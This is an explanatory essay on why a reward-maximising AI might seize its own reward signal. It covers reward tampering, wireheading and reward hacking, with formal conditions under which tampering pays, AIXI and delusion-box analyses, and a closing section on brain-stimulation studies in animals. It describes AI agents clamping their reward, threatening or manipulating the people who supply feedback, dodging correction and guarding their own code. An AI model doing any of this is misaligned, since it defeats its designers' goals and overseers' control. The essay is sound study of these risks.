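# Why a reward-maximising AI may seize its own reward signal

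## What does it mean to make reward itself the goal?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring in a numerical reward. The program is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is called the environment. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, describe the interaction as a loop. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later, the environment returns a new state and the reward, which is a single number. The agent chooses actions using a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every available action in every state. It learns by changing this policy to bring in more reward.

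One of the textbook's examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The robot registers only whether its battery is high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, go back to the charger. It gets a reward of +1 for each can and -3 if the battery runs flat and it has to be rescued. The robot has to learn from these rewards how long to keep searching on a low battery, which depends on the odds of running flat.

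Chasing only the next reward would be a poor way to run such a robot, so the usual objective is the return, the sum of all future rewards with each one weighted down for delay:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much a reward one step later counts compared with one now. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward that comes ten steps after the next one carries about 35 per cent of its weight. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts, and later rewards count for more as $\gamma$ gets closer to 1. Discounting also keeps the sum finite for an agent that never stops. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Since $G_t = R_{t+1} +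 \gamma G_{t+1}$, returns can be worked out backwards. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an endless run of 7s adds up to 70, so a reward of 2 followed by that run comes to $2 + 0.9 \times 70 = 65$. Chance plays a part in most environments and in many policies, so strictly the agent maximises the expected return, the average over everything that might happen.

Sutton's "reward hypothesis" makes a large assumption, that a stream of numbers can represent any goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out when this holds. It treats a goal as a ranking of possible histories (sequences of observations and actions) and of gambles between histories. The ranking has to obey the four standard axioms of expected utility theory, plus a new one about time: adding the same experience to the start of two histories must scale the difference in value between them by a factor, the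 discount, that depends only on that experience. A reward function can reproduce the ranking exactly if and only if all five axioms hold. For instance, a designer who finds justice and mercy impossible to compare violates the axiom of completeness, which requires every pair of options to be comparable.

Bowling and colleagues also ask whose ranking it is. The goals may belong to the agent, which can then compute the reward from its own observations. More often they belong to a designer, who watches from outside, may see more than the agent does, and supplies the reward as a learning signal. The theorem also holds in the designer's case. But it concerns only whether a suitable reward function exists, not whether the number a real machine receives will continue to be that function's output.

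### The wish, the function and the signal

The word "reward" is used loosely for three things. The first is the designer's goal, which for the can robot is a tidy office. The second is the reward function, the rule or program that turns information about the world into a number, here perhaps one point for each can that a sensor in the bin registers. The third is the reward signal, the number that reaches the agent. When the robot works as intended, tidying the office earns points under the function, and the signal matches those points. But a robot that tipped out its bin and collected the same cans again would earn more points without making the office tidier. A robot that wrote a large number straight into the memory cell where its reward arrives would raise the signal without using the reward function.

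Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, built a toy world that makes the split precise. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, and its designer wants diamonds, not rocks, in a goal area. With $D_t$ diamonds and $K_t$ rocks in the area at time $t$, the agent observes the reward

$$R_t = \Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t D_t + \Theta^{\text{rock}}_t K_t$$

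where each $\Theta$ is a setting of either +1 or −1. The designer intends +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The program starts with the wrong settings, which favour rocks, and a visit to a tile that represents the user puts them right. The catch is that the settings themselves sit on tiles of the same grid, and an agent that steps on one flips it. The agent that does best by its observed reward switches both settings to +1 and then pushes everything it can find into the goal area. With one diamond and two rocks there, it observes a reward of 3. The intended function would have given −1.

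Everitt and colleagues use the term "reward process" for everything that produces the reward: the implemented reward function, the sensors that supply its data and, often, a channel through which the user can revise the function. The people who give feedback are also part of the process.

Sutton and Barto's framework excludes the trick with the tiles by convention. It treats anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. That includes a robot's motors and sensors, and also the computation of reward, even when this happens inside the machine's own body. Their reason is that the reward defines the agent's task, and so must lie "beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". The agent may know exactly how its reward is computed and still be unable to set it, much as a person may know how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

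Standard formulations of reinforcement learning assume that the reward an agent observes always matches the true reward. *REALab* (2020), which presents a framework for experiments on tampering, calls this the secure feedback assumption. It is a sensible way to pose a learning problem, and it is nearly true for a board game on a laboratory computer. For a machine acting in the wider world, it relies on the machine being too weak to interfere with its reward. The assumption fails when the agent and the mechanism that produces its feedback are part of the same causally connected world, as they are for any robot or office assistant. The reward function is then typically a program on a nearby computer, and its sensors are objects in a room. Even a video game can be vulnerable. Everitt and colleagues point to a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making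 particular sequences of moves, which a capable enough agent could in principle use to write its own score.

Whether the convention holds therefore depends on what the agent can do, which can change even if the hardware doesn't. If an agent learns to set its reward at will, the reward is inside the boundary by the textbook's own rule, and it no longer defines a task.

### Bostrom's example

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up this possibility in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than any human. Bostrom distinguishes final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it wants only as a means. He then supposes that a machine has the final goal of maximising the "time-discounted integral of your future reward signal". This is the return again, in continuous time:

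$$\int_0^{\infty} e^{-\lambda s}\, r(t+s)\, ds$$

where $r$ is the strength of the signal and $e^{-\lambda}$ does the work of $\gamma$ for each unit of time. The attraction for a programmer is plain. Happiness is very hard to define in code, while this goal is easy, and engineers already use reinforcement learning algorithms routinely.

Bostrom objects that the goal has a perverse instantiation, his term for a way of meeting a goal's stated criteria that violates what its programmers intended. His simplest example is the goal "Make us smile". A superintelligent machine could meet it by paralysing human facial muscles into permanent beaming smiles, which scores better than telling jokes because the smiles never stop. If the programmers forbid direct interference with the face, the machine can stimulate the part of the motor cortex that controls it. The machine may well know what the programmers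 meant, but its goal is smiles, and their intentions matter only as a means to that goal. John Danaher, who summarised the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), attributes the programmers' failure to foresee such outcomes to human biases and filters. People do not consider ways of meeting a goal that are far from what they would expect, and a machine may lack those filters.

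Katja Grace, in her reading-group notes *Superintelligence 12* (2014), traces the idea to stories of genies and King Midas. One reader replied that fictional genies twist wishes on purpose, to teach a lesson about rash requests, whereas the machine in Bostrom's examples simply does exactly what the goal requires, at the expense of whatever the goal left out.

The perverse instantiation of the reward goal is to short-circuit the pathway that carries the reward signal and clamp the signal at its maximum. Bostrom calls this wireheading, a word from science fiction about electrical stimulation of the brain. Once the signal is clamped, a trainer who rewards good behaviour would have no further reward to offer. Wireheading is a clearer case than the smile example, because it literally maximises the reward signal, whereas one can argue about whether a paralysed face is really smiling.

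Making reward itself the goal means that the agent values the reward signal, the number it receives, and values cans, diamonds or a satisfied trainer only so far as they raise it. If the can robot's final goal were instead an office without cans, writing numbers into its own memory would not help, because the cans would still be there. Bostrom later makes the same point in terms of perception, describing reward as certain specially designated percepts that the agent aims to receive more of.

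Bostrom stipulates, for the sake of the example, that the agent's goal is reward itself. When the textbook describes an agent's goal as maximising reward, it describes the objective that a learning algorithm works towards. Whether the trained system comes to want reward is a further question. Bostrom leaves some room for this doubt when he writes that a reinforcement learning agent's final goal, in so far as it has one at all, is future reward.

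### Wireheading, tampering and hacking

Writers use several terms for this kind of misbehaviour, often inconsistently. Reward hacking, the broadest, means getting reward without doing the intended task, by any route, including loopholes that leave the reward process intact. Reward tampering means improperly influencing the reward process itself, and Everitt and colleagues expressly exclude merely "gaming" a badly written reward function. Wireheading is the hardest to define precisely, but in the broad sense it means that an agent takes control of its own reward signal instead of earning reward as intended.

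Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Defining AI wireheading*, tried to draw the boundaries of wireheading with one example. An AI that controls the weather has the task of increasing air pressure and gets a reward for doing so. Armstrong goes through different things it might do, starting inside the machine and working outwards. The table adds Everitt and colleagues' distinction between influencing the reward function and influencing the information it receives.

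| What the AI does | Armstrong's verdict | Kind of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites its internal reward counter | Clearly wireheading | Tampering with the reward function or its output |
| Modifies the input wire to the counter | Clearly wireheading | Tampering with the reward function or its output |
| Threatens the humans who decide what to put on the wire | Clearly wireheading | Tampering with the reward function, by way of people |
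| Takes over the world's barometers and sets them to read high | Clearly wireheading | Tampering with the inputs |
| Builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air | Clearly wireheading | Tampering with the inputs |
| Fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide | A failure, but not wireheading | Reward hacking without tampering |

The threat counts as tampering with the reward function because the humans decide what goes on the wire, so in this set-up their judgement is the reward function, or a large part of it. The domes are an odder case, because each barometer correctly measures the pressure of the air around it, but that air no longer has anything to do with the weather. With the carbon dioxide, pressure really does rise all over the planet, and the barometers measure it correctly. The fault is in the goal as written, since whoever asked for higher pressure presumably wanted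 better weather. Armstrong concludes that a perverse instantiation need not involve wireheading.

Armstrong draws a definition from these cases. An agent with some implicit goal wireheads if, instead of moving towards that goal, it manipulates a narrow channel that is meant to measure the goal and that will fail to do so after the manipulation. "Narrow" is the most important word in the definition. A counter, a wire, a few officials and a set of barometers are all tiny compared with the atmosphere, while flooding the sky with gas is an intervention as large as the goal itself. Armstrong prefers this definition to the common practice of drawing a causal diagram of one set-up and calling one violation of it wireheading, which is correct for that set-up but misses other cases. He also thinks it too loose to count every divergence between a true objective and a substitute. A school that teaches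 to the test, for example, is optimising a proxy, but it does so by teaching and has not seized control of the marks.

Tampering includes some behaviour that hardly resembles wireheading. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent can walk around the user so that nobody corrects its mistaken preference for rocks. Everitt and colleagues count this as tampering, even though the agent has touched no sensor or setting, because the designer was relying on the agent to visit the user. They also mention a possible real case, the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to generate more "likes". If this is true, and the algorithms are meant to serve useful content, they already tamper with the people who produce their reward.

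The boundary of what counts as wireheading is still disputed in several places. Armstrong himself describes a hard case, in which the small domes grow until they merge into one dome around the whole planet. That dome would raise the pressure for everybody, and nobody would call it wireheading, yet there is no obvious size at which the small domes stop qualifying. A commenter objected that this series is artificial, because no reasonably simple objective would lead an optimiser to build middling domes, so it would jump from one extreme to the other. That may be right about what machines would build, but it doesn't make the definition of wireheading more precise.

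In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to circle endlessly, hitting the same targets for points, instead of finishing the course. The Next Web (2021) presents this as an example of what some researchers call wireheading. Armstrong doubts that it is, because hitting targets is part of the game's purpose and the game world is so small that the score is not a narrow measure compared with the task. He grants that the same circling would come closer to wireheading in a much richer game such as SimCity, where the score is meant to reflect the running of an entire city. Everitt and colleagues distinguish gaming a reward from tampering with it, and the size of the world doesn't affect that distinction. Here the agent gamed its reward, because it exploited a poor scoring rule and left the scoring machinery alone.

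Other sources define wireheading differently. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) uses the term only for rewriting the reward function's source code and lists input manipulation separately, which would exclude both of Armstrong's barometer cases. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, considers one kind of input manipulation the most exact analogue of wireheading. In this case, an agent raises the reward it observes by acting through a "delusion box". Hibbard adds that an agent with no reward signal can do nothing precisely analogous, whereas Armstrong's definition requires only a goal and something that measures it.

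None of these definitions can be applied by examining the machine alone. If two programs are competing for the highest score and their owners do not care how they get it, then seizing the scoreboard counts as success. This is why Armstrong says that wireheading is in the eye of the beholder. Everitt and colleagues reach a similar result formally. In a standard model of states, actions and rewards, no part of the world is identified as the reward function, so whether an agent has tampered with it depends on an interpretation that the designer adds to the model.

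One reader asked Armstrong why we should distinguish wireheading from other reward hacking if the remedy is always a reward function that matches the real goal. Another replied that different failures may need different remedies, and the weather machine example supports this. A perfect reward function would not protect against an agent that can overwrite the function's output, and tamper-proof barometers would do nothing about the carbon dioxide.

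## Why would clamping the signal be the best plan for a reward maximiser?

Most reward signals have a largest possible value. Either the designer has chosen a scale, such as 0 to 1, or the number has to fit into a memory cell of limited size. Call this largest value $r_{\max}$. The reward that comes $k$ steps after the next one can then add at most $\gamma^k r_{\max}$ to the return, so

$$G_t \le \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{\max} = \frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

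No policy can earn more than this, whatever the task or trainer, and a signal that stays at its maximum from now on gives exactly this much. An agent that can clamp its signal at once therefore cannot do better than to clamp it. An agent that leaves the signal alone can match this total only by earning the maximum reward at every step, for ever, and few tasks allow that. The can robot gets a point only when it finds a can, but it would get one at every step if its signal were stuck at +1. The same reasoning covers Bostrom's continuous version of the goal, where the ceiling is $r_{\max}/\lambda$.

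Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a version of the result that holds for every discount factor. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that one action sets the observed reward to 1, and that the agent can take this action in any state. Each honest action earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ on average, which is less than 1. Tampering at every step is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, which equals $1 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Doing one step of honest work first, and behaving as well as possible afterwards, is worth at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The gap is at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$ for any $\gamma$, so even an agent that cares only about its next reward would tamper. Their example is a language model that grades its own answers and receives the grade as its reward, so it can give itself full marks whatever it writes.

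If the reward had no largest possible value, there would be no best plan, because a larger number would always beat the one the agent had just written. *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2014) describes how a machine might then try to convert all the matter in the universe into memory to store an ever larger number. A fixed number format prevents this only as long as the agent doesn't change the format.

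### When is a delay worth accepting?

Africa and Ting's tampering action is free and takes effect immediately. A machine that had to find the right wire, or break into the computer that calculates its reward, would lose time. Suppose that tampering is certain to work but takes $d$ steps, during which the agent earns nothing, and that honest work pays $w$ per step. The two plans are worth

$$V_{\text{honest}} = \frac{w}{1-\gamma}, \qquad V_{\text{tamper}} = \frac{\gamma^d\, r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

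The denominators cancel, and tampering is the better plan when

$$\gamma^d > \frac{w}{r_{\max}}$$

The left side is the share of the ceiling still available after the first $d$ steps, and the right side is the share that honest work earns. The table applies this to an agent that earns 0.6 per step honestly, can earn at most 1 per step, and needs 20 steps to take over the signal.

| Discount factor | Honest work | Tampering after 20 steps | Longest delay at which tampering still wins |
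|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 1.2 | 4 steps |
| 0.95 | 12 | 7.2 | 9 steps |
| 0.99 | 60 | 81.8 | 50 steps |
| 0.999 | 600 | 980.2 | 510 steps |

At $\gamma = 0.9$ the agent does much better by continuing its job, since nearly nine tenths of the discounted reward it could ever earn lies within the first 20 steps. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it gives up less than a fifth of the total during those steps, and tampering earns it much more. For this agent, tampering becomes the better plan once the discount factor exceeds about 0.975. Designers who want an agent to handle long projects have to choose a high discount factor, which also makes a long detour to the reward signal worthwhile.

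The choice also depends on $w$, the reward per step for doing the job honestly. If $w$ were 0.95, then at $\gamma = 0.99$ the agent would give up at most five steps of reward to gain control of its signal. But the delay counts against tampering only because the agent gets no reward while it prepares. If it could do its job as usual during that time, it would get $w$ up to step $d$ and $r_{\max}$ from then on. That is better than getting $w$ throughout for any discount factor above zero, however long the preparation takes.

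These sums leave out the risk that the attempt fails and the risk that the trainer prevents or undoes it. Both risks make tampering less attractive.

### What the agent has to know and be able to do

The inequality compares two plans, so it does not apply to an agent that never considers the second. A chess program that models only board positions cannot rank the plan "alter the reward sensor" against any other, because no sequence of chess moves alters a sensor.

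Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, use chess to show what changes when the model is richer. Their agent gets 1 for a win and -1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent agent will try to win, while a sufficiently intelligent one will realise that it can modify its sensors to report the maximum. They separate the inner reward, which is the judge's verdict on the state of the game, from the observed reward, which is what reaches the agent after any interference. For a single decision, a reinforcement learning agent picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

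$$V(a) = \sum_{s,\,r} B(s \mid a)\, B(r \mid s)\, r$$

Here $B(s \mid a)$ is the agent's estimate of the probability that the action leads to state $s$, and $B(r \mid s)$ is its estimate of the probability that it will then observe reward $r$. The inner reward does not appear in the formula. If the agent predicts that an altered sensor will almost certainly show a 1, a state with that sensor scores close to 1 even if the agent has lost the game. The agent can act on this score without any false belief, because it can know that it has not won and still correctly predict that it will observe a 1.

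For clamping to be its best plan, the agent must represent its reward signal as something its actions can change. It also needs the means to change the signal, such as an arm that reaches the sensor or access to the right computer. And it has to plan far enough ahead to take the resulting reward into account. Africa and Ting add that control over the signal must last. A single step at the maximum would rarely justify a long preparation.

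An agent that plans in this way is an idealisation. Learning algorithms adjust a policy by trial and error, and may settle on tampering without comparing any plans, even when a comparison would favour honest work. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents trained with PPO, a common algorithm, wireheaded a signal whose return had a proven cap, even though solving the task was optimal at every setting the experimenters checked. A trained system also may not aim at reward at all, even if the comparison favours tampering.

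### AIXI, an ideal reward maximiser

Theorists study the question using AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent with unlimited computing power, so that their conclusions do not depend on the details of a particular algorithm. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000. It starts with no knowledge of its environment and considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. Each environment $\nu$ gets an initial weight of $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, so each extra bit halves the weight. At every step AIXI receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward, and uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the environments that predicted it. It then works through all possible futures and takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected return. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026),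 no agent gets more reward on average across all computable environments under the same weights, although AIXI does not get the most reward in every environment. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate $K(\nu)$ in general.

AIXI receives reward as part of its input from the environment. Some of the programs it considers as models of that environment generate reward from the trainer's approval, and others generate it from the voltage on a wire that the trainer normally controls. Both kinds can fit everything AIXI has seen as long as nobody interferes with the wire, but they generate different rewards if AIXI takes control of it. Once the voltage-based programs have enough weight, a plan to seize the wire has a higher expected return than any plan to please the trainer.

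According to *Delusion Box*, a short reference article, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do. A later paper, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, which borrows much of its design from AIXI, treats this as established. It states that nobody can make AIXI solve arbitrary tasks because it eventually degenerates into "reward hijacking". Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write more cautiously in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI's drive to maximise return would "arguably" lead it to seek power at its creators' expense, whatever kind of rewards they chose.

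AIXI may never find out that it can clamp its reward signal. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a master's thesis on AIXI and its relatives, recounts a theorem by Laurent Orseau that in some environments AIXI never reaches the best policy. At some point it expects less reward from exploring further than from sticking with what it knows, so it stops exploring. With an unlucky choice of initial weights, it can even stay in a corner for ever because it expects the neighbouring squares to be traps.

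AIXI also treats itself as outside its environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not inside the game. AIXI's model includes the reward wire, which is part of the environment, but not the machine that runs its own calculations, which the environment could damage. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* suggests that a reinforcement learning agent with this defect may be unable to protect or improve its own hardware, and so may never become superintelligent. However, a reward maximiser need not treat itself as an outsider and so need not have this defect. Wyeth and Hutter review several variants of AIXI that treat the agent's own actions as part of the world it has to predict.

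### The delusion box

Hibbard's closest analogue of wireheading, the delusion box, comes from Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They wanted to know which kinds of ideal agent would deceive themselves if they could, so they gave AIXI-like agents a device for rewriting their own inputs. In their model, the ordinary world produces an observation $o^e_t$ at each step, and this passes through the box before it reaches the agent:

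$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

Each of the agent's actions has two parts: the function $d_t$, which the agent writes as a program for the box, and an ordinary action in the world. At the start the box passes everything through unchanged, and an agent that prefers the truth can leave it that way. Ring and Orseau compare four agents that choose actions by the same formula but differ in what they value and how they weigh the future.

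The reinforcement-learning agent values the reward in its observations, on a scale from 0 to 1. It programs the box to show a constant 1. Since it doesn't know at first whether the world contains such a box, Ring and Orseau work out how confident it has to be. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box's existence and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Trying the box is worth more than $P$ per step. Not trying it is worth less than $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if a world without a box would pay full reward all the time. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

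$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

For an agent that expects 0.6 from honest work, the threshold is about 71 per cent. The true threshold would usually be lower, because the derivation assumes that if there is no box, trying to use one earns nothing and honest work earns the maximum reward.

The goal-seeking agent gets no reward signal. Its utility function specifies a goal that it can achieve once, and the value of achieving it halves with every step of delay. This agent also uses the box, because its utility function recognises success from observations alone. It can program the box to display the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. If that sequence takes three steps and achieving the goal in the world takes ten, faking it is the better plan as soon as the agent gives the box a probability above $2^{3-10}$, which is less than 1 per cent. Removing the reward signal is therefore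 not enough to prevent self-deception, because the goal must also concern something other than the agent's inputs.

The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. The real world is complicated, so the agent keeps making errors. Once it puts more than half of its weight on environments with a box, it sets the box to produce an easily predictable sequence and stops observing the world.

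Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves as its designers would want. It values ruling out hypotheses about its environment, so it looks for observations it cannot predict. It would learn nothing new about the outside world from its own program for the box, and running that program would hide the observations it could learn from. Ring and Orseau argue that it will not use the box consistently, and conclude that this kind of agent may be the best suited to artificial general intelligence.

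That recommendation is weaker than the rest of the paper. Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" backed by "arguments", and the one about the knowledge-seeking agent strictly covers only a version that already knows which environment it is in. They expect the learning version to behave similarly. Aslanides later ran three knowledge-seeking agents in a small simulated maze, and two of them failed in a different way. These two seek observations they consider improbable, so when Aslanides put a source of random noise next to their starting point, they watched it and stopped exploring. The third, which values only a reduction in its own uncertainty, ignored the noise. An agent that wants only knowledge also has no particular reason to do what anybody asks.

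The reinforcement-learning agent loses less information by using the box than the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents do. Those two have to replace all their observations, so they can no longer see what is happening in the world. The reinforcement-learning agent needs to overwrite only one number, its reward, and can leave the rest of its observations unchanged, so it can still notice and respond to anything that might take the box away.

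In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the world read and rewrite the agent's program, which makes the agent mortal. In the simple case they consider, the only alternative to the original program is a "simpleton" that sets the box to show zero. The best reinforcement-learning agent then gets full reward exactly as long as its program survives, so it behaves identically to an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code.

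### Reward as the only goal

In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey argues more generally that in the real world reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. Human goals are different, so highly intelligent agents of this type "will often work at cross-purposes to us".

Even if a designer sets up the reward process to give reward only when human goals are met, an agent that wants only reward has no reason to keep that process as it is. The process is part of the world, and the agent has a reason to change it if another arrangement would yield more reward. The trainer's decisions also affect reward, so the agent has a reason to predict them and, where this would increase its reward, to manipulate them.

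On this view, wireheading is not a malfunction, and a more intelligent agent would be better at it. To prevent this, Dewey proposed agents that treat their observations as evidence about an initially unknown utility function and try to maximise that function instead of reward.

### A tile worth ten quadrillion

Aslanides built a small demonstration of the argument in AIXIjs, a program that runs simplified versions of AIXI in a web browser. The agent moves around a maze of tiles, one of which is a dispenser. In the standard set-up, the maze is ten tiles by ten, each move gives a reward of -1, and standing on the dispenser gives a reward of 100 three times out of four. The agent starts without the dispenser's location and has to search for it.

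For the wireheading demonstration, Aslanides added a tile that lets the agent modify its own sensors. Once it does, every percept carries the largest reward the software allows, which is the biggest whole number JavaScript handles safely (about $10^{16}$). At first the agent explores normally and looks for the dispenser. When the tile comes within six steps, the agent abandons the search and heads straight there. Every action then brings the same enormous reward, so the agent has no incentive to do anything useful.

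The agent turns towards the tile before it first steps on it, so its model of the maze must already include what the tile does. The demonstration therefore shows what a reward maximiser does with an opportunity it understands, but not how a machine would discover one.

The experiment also distinguishes how much an agent values later rewards from how far ahead it plans, both of which are called far-sightedness. With the thesis's usual discount factor of 0.99 and an honest reward of about 75 per step, the delay condition implies that reaching the tile would be worth more than 3,000 steps without reward. Yet the agent ignored the tile when it was seven steps away. Its planner looked only six steps ahead, because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with search depth, and a reward beyond that depth had no influence on its choice, whatever its size.

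## How far does the comparison with drugs and brain stimulation hold?

The science fiction writer Larry Niven coined the word "wirehead". Bostrom cites a work that Niven published in 1973, but the word goes back to the novella *Death by Ecstasy*, first published in 1969 as *The Organleggers*. Niven's wireheads have an implant that sends current into the brain's pleasure centre, and they usually die because they neglect everything else. Yampolskiy traces the term to experiments on rats in the 1950s. Niven's stories mention the rats, so the idea does go back to those experiments, though the word does not.

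### Electrodes in rats and people

James Olds and Peter Milner discovered at McGill University in 1953 that brain stimulation can be rewarding. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), Olds was using a hand-held button to send quarter-second shocks into the brain of a rat in an open field. He noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last shock.

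Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, let rats switch on the current themselves. NeuWrite West's blog post on the paper, *Olds & Milner, 1954*, describes the design. Each press of a large lever sent a brief pulse into one spot in the rat's brain. After three hours, the experimenters disconnected the lever and watched for another 30 minutes. They measured the share of 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once. Four rats had electrodes in the septal area, just above the hypothalamus in the middle of the brain. They pressed in 75 to 92 per cent of the intervals when the lever worked and in 6 to 21 per cent when it did not. At many other sites the current made no difference, and at some the rats tried hard to avoid it.

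Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, measured how strong the effect was. Without any current, a rat pressed the pedal about 25 times in the first hour and no more than about five times an hour after that. At the most rewarding sites, rats pressed up to 7,000 times an hour. To check whether this was just a compulsive movement in a cramped box, Olds made rats run a maze for the stimulation. They improved from day to day and ended up running as fast as hungry rats that ran for food. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that gave them increasingly painful shocks to the feet. Well-fed rats endured far more pain for the stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured for a meal.

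Retellings often exaggerate what happened next. Yampolskiy, for example, writes that self-stimulation displaced all interest in sex, sleep, food and water and led to an early death, and that the appetite for it seems insatiable. One of Olds's rats, with an electrode in its hypothalamus, did press more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, but then it slept before going back to the pedal. Rats with electrodes further forward in the brain seemed to have had enough after a while. One of them pressed 1,000 times in an hour when it had access to the pedal for an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had access for 24 hours. Rats did starve in later experiments, but there they could get food and stimulation only during the same limited period each day, so a rat that spent that period at the lever could not eat later.

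Researchers have found the effect in every vertebrate they have tested. Bursten and Delgado reported it in monkeys as early as 1958, in *Positive reinforcement induced by intracerebral stimulation in the monkey*. The evidence from humans is mostly single cases. In 1972 the psychiatrist Robert Heath described a subject, known as B-19, who reported "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth" and pleaded for a few more presses whenever Heath's team took the device away. In 1986 Portenoy and colleagues described a patient who could operate a stimulator at home. She spent whole days using it, ignored her family and hygiene, and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. These cases show that people can react as the rats did, but not how common that reaction would be.

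### How many animals become compulsive?

An electrode excites whatever cells are near its tip. Newer experiments target only the cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger whose level rises in response to food, sex and all addictive drugs. Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015), in *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, made these cells sensitive to light in mice and placed an optical fibre above them, so that pressing a lever fired a laser into the brain. Each mouse could have up to 80 stimulations in a two-hour session, and the mice were soon using all 80 within the first hour. They pressed much less after an injection of cocaine, which suggests that the drug and the laser act on the same circuits.

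After twelve days of training and three baseline sessions, Pascoli and colleagues added a punishment. Every third stimulation came with a half-second electric shock to the feet, strong enough to stop mice from pressing for sugar water. Of 34 mice, 23 carried on almost as before, ten cut their stimulations by more than 80 per cent, and one fell in between. They repeated the test with mice that pressed for cocaine or sugar water.

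Two later studies used similar shocks. Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues (2022), in *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum*, tested cocaine again. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, tested dopamine stimulation in three groups of mice. In these groups, 6 of 20, 6 of 20 and 12 of 24 mice carried on despite the shocks. The table combines the three groups.

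| Reward | Study | Mice that carried on despite the shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct dopamine stimulation | Pascoli and colleagues, 2015 | 23 of 34 (68%) |
| Direct dopamine stimulation | Yang and colleagues, 2026 | 24 of 64 (38%) |
| Cocaine | Pascoli and colleagues, 2015 | 5 of 22 (23%) |
| Cocaine | Pascoli and colleagues, 2022 | 8 of 35 (23%) |
| Sugar water | Pascoli and colleagues, 2015 | 0 of 13 |

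The cocaine figures agree with each other and with a 2020 review by Lüscher, Robbins and Everitt. *The transition to compulsion in addiction* reports that about 20 per cent of rats on cocaine become compulsive, compared with about 50 per cent of animals that stimulate their dopamine cells. The 2015 paper suggests that direct stimulation may be much more addictive than any drug. Yang's results make that less certain, since the figure was 30 per cent in two of the three groups, although the studies used different rules for deciding which mice counted as compulsive.

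The mice that carried on were no more or less sensitive to pain than the others, and they had not been willing to work harder for the laser before the shocks began. They differed in the activity of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region that helps to compare the values of different options. When Pascoli and colleagues damped this region, only 5 of 16 mice kept pressing despite the shocks. When they stopped damping it, 14 of the same 16 did, although having already been through the punishment once may have affected the result. In a follow-up, *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction* (2018), Pascoli and colleagues strengthened the connections from this region to the striatum, which lies deeper in the brain. This made mice that had given up start pressing compulsively.

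Mice that get the same stimulation split into two groups, because their behaviour also depends on circuits that weigh the reward against the shock. This is one difference from Bostrom's machine. For an agent that maximises return, a shock is one more term in the sum of rewards, and two agents with the same signal, discount factor and beliefs would value the same plan equally.

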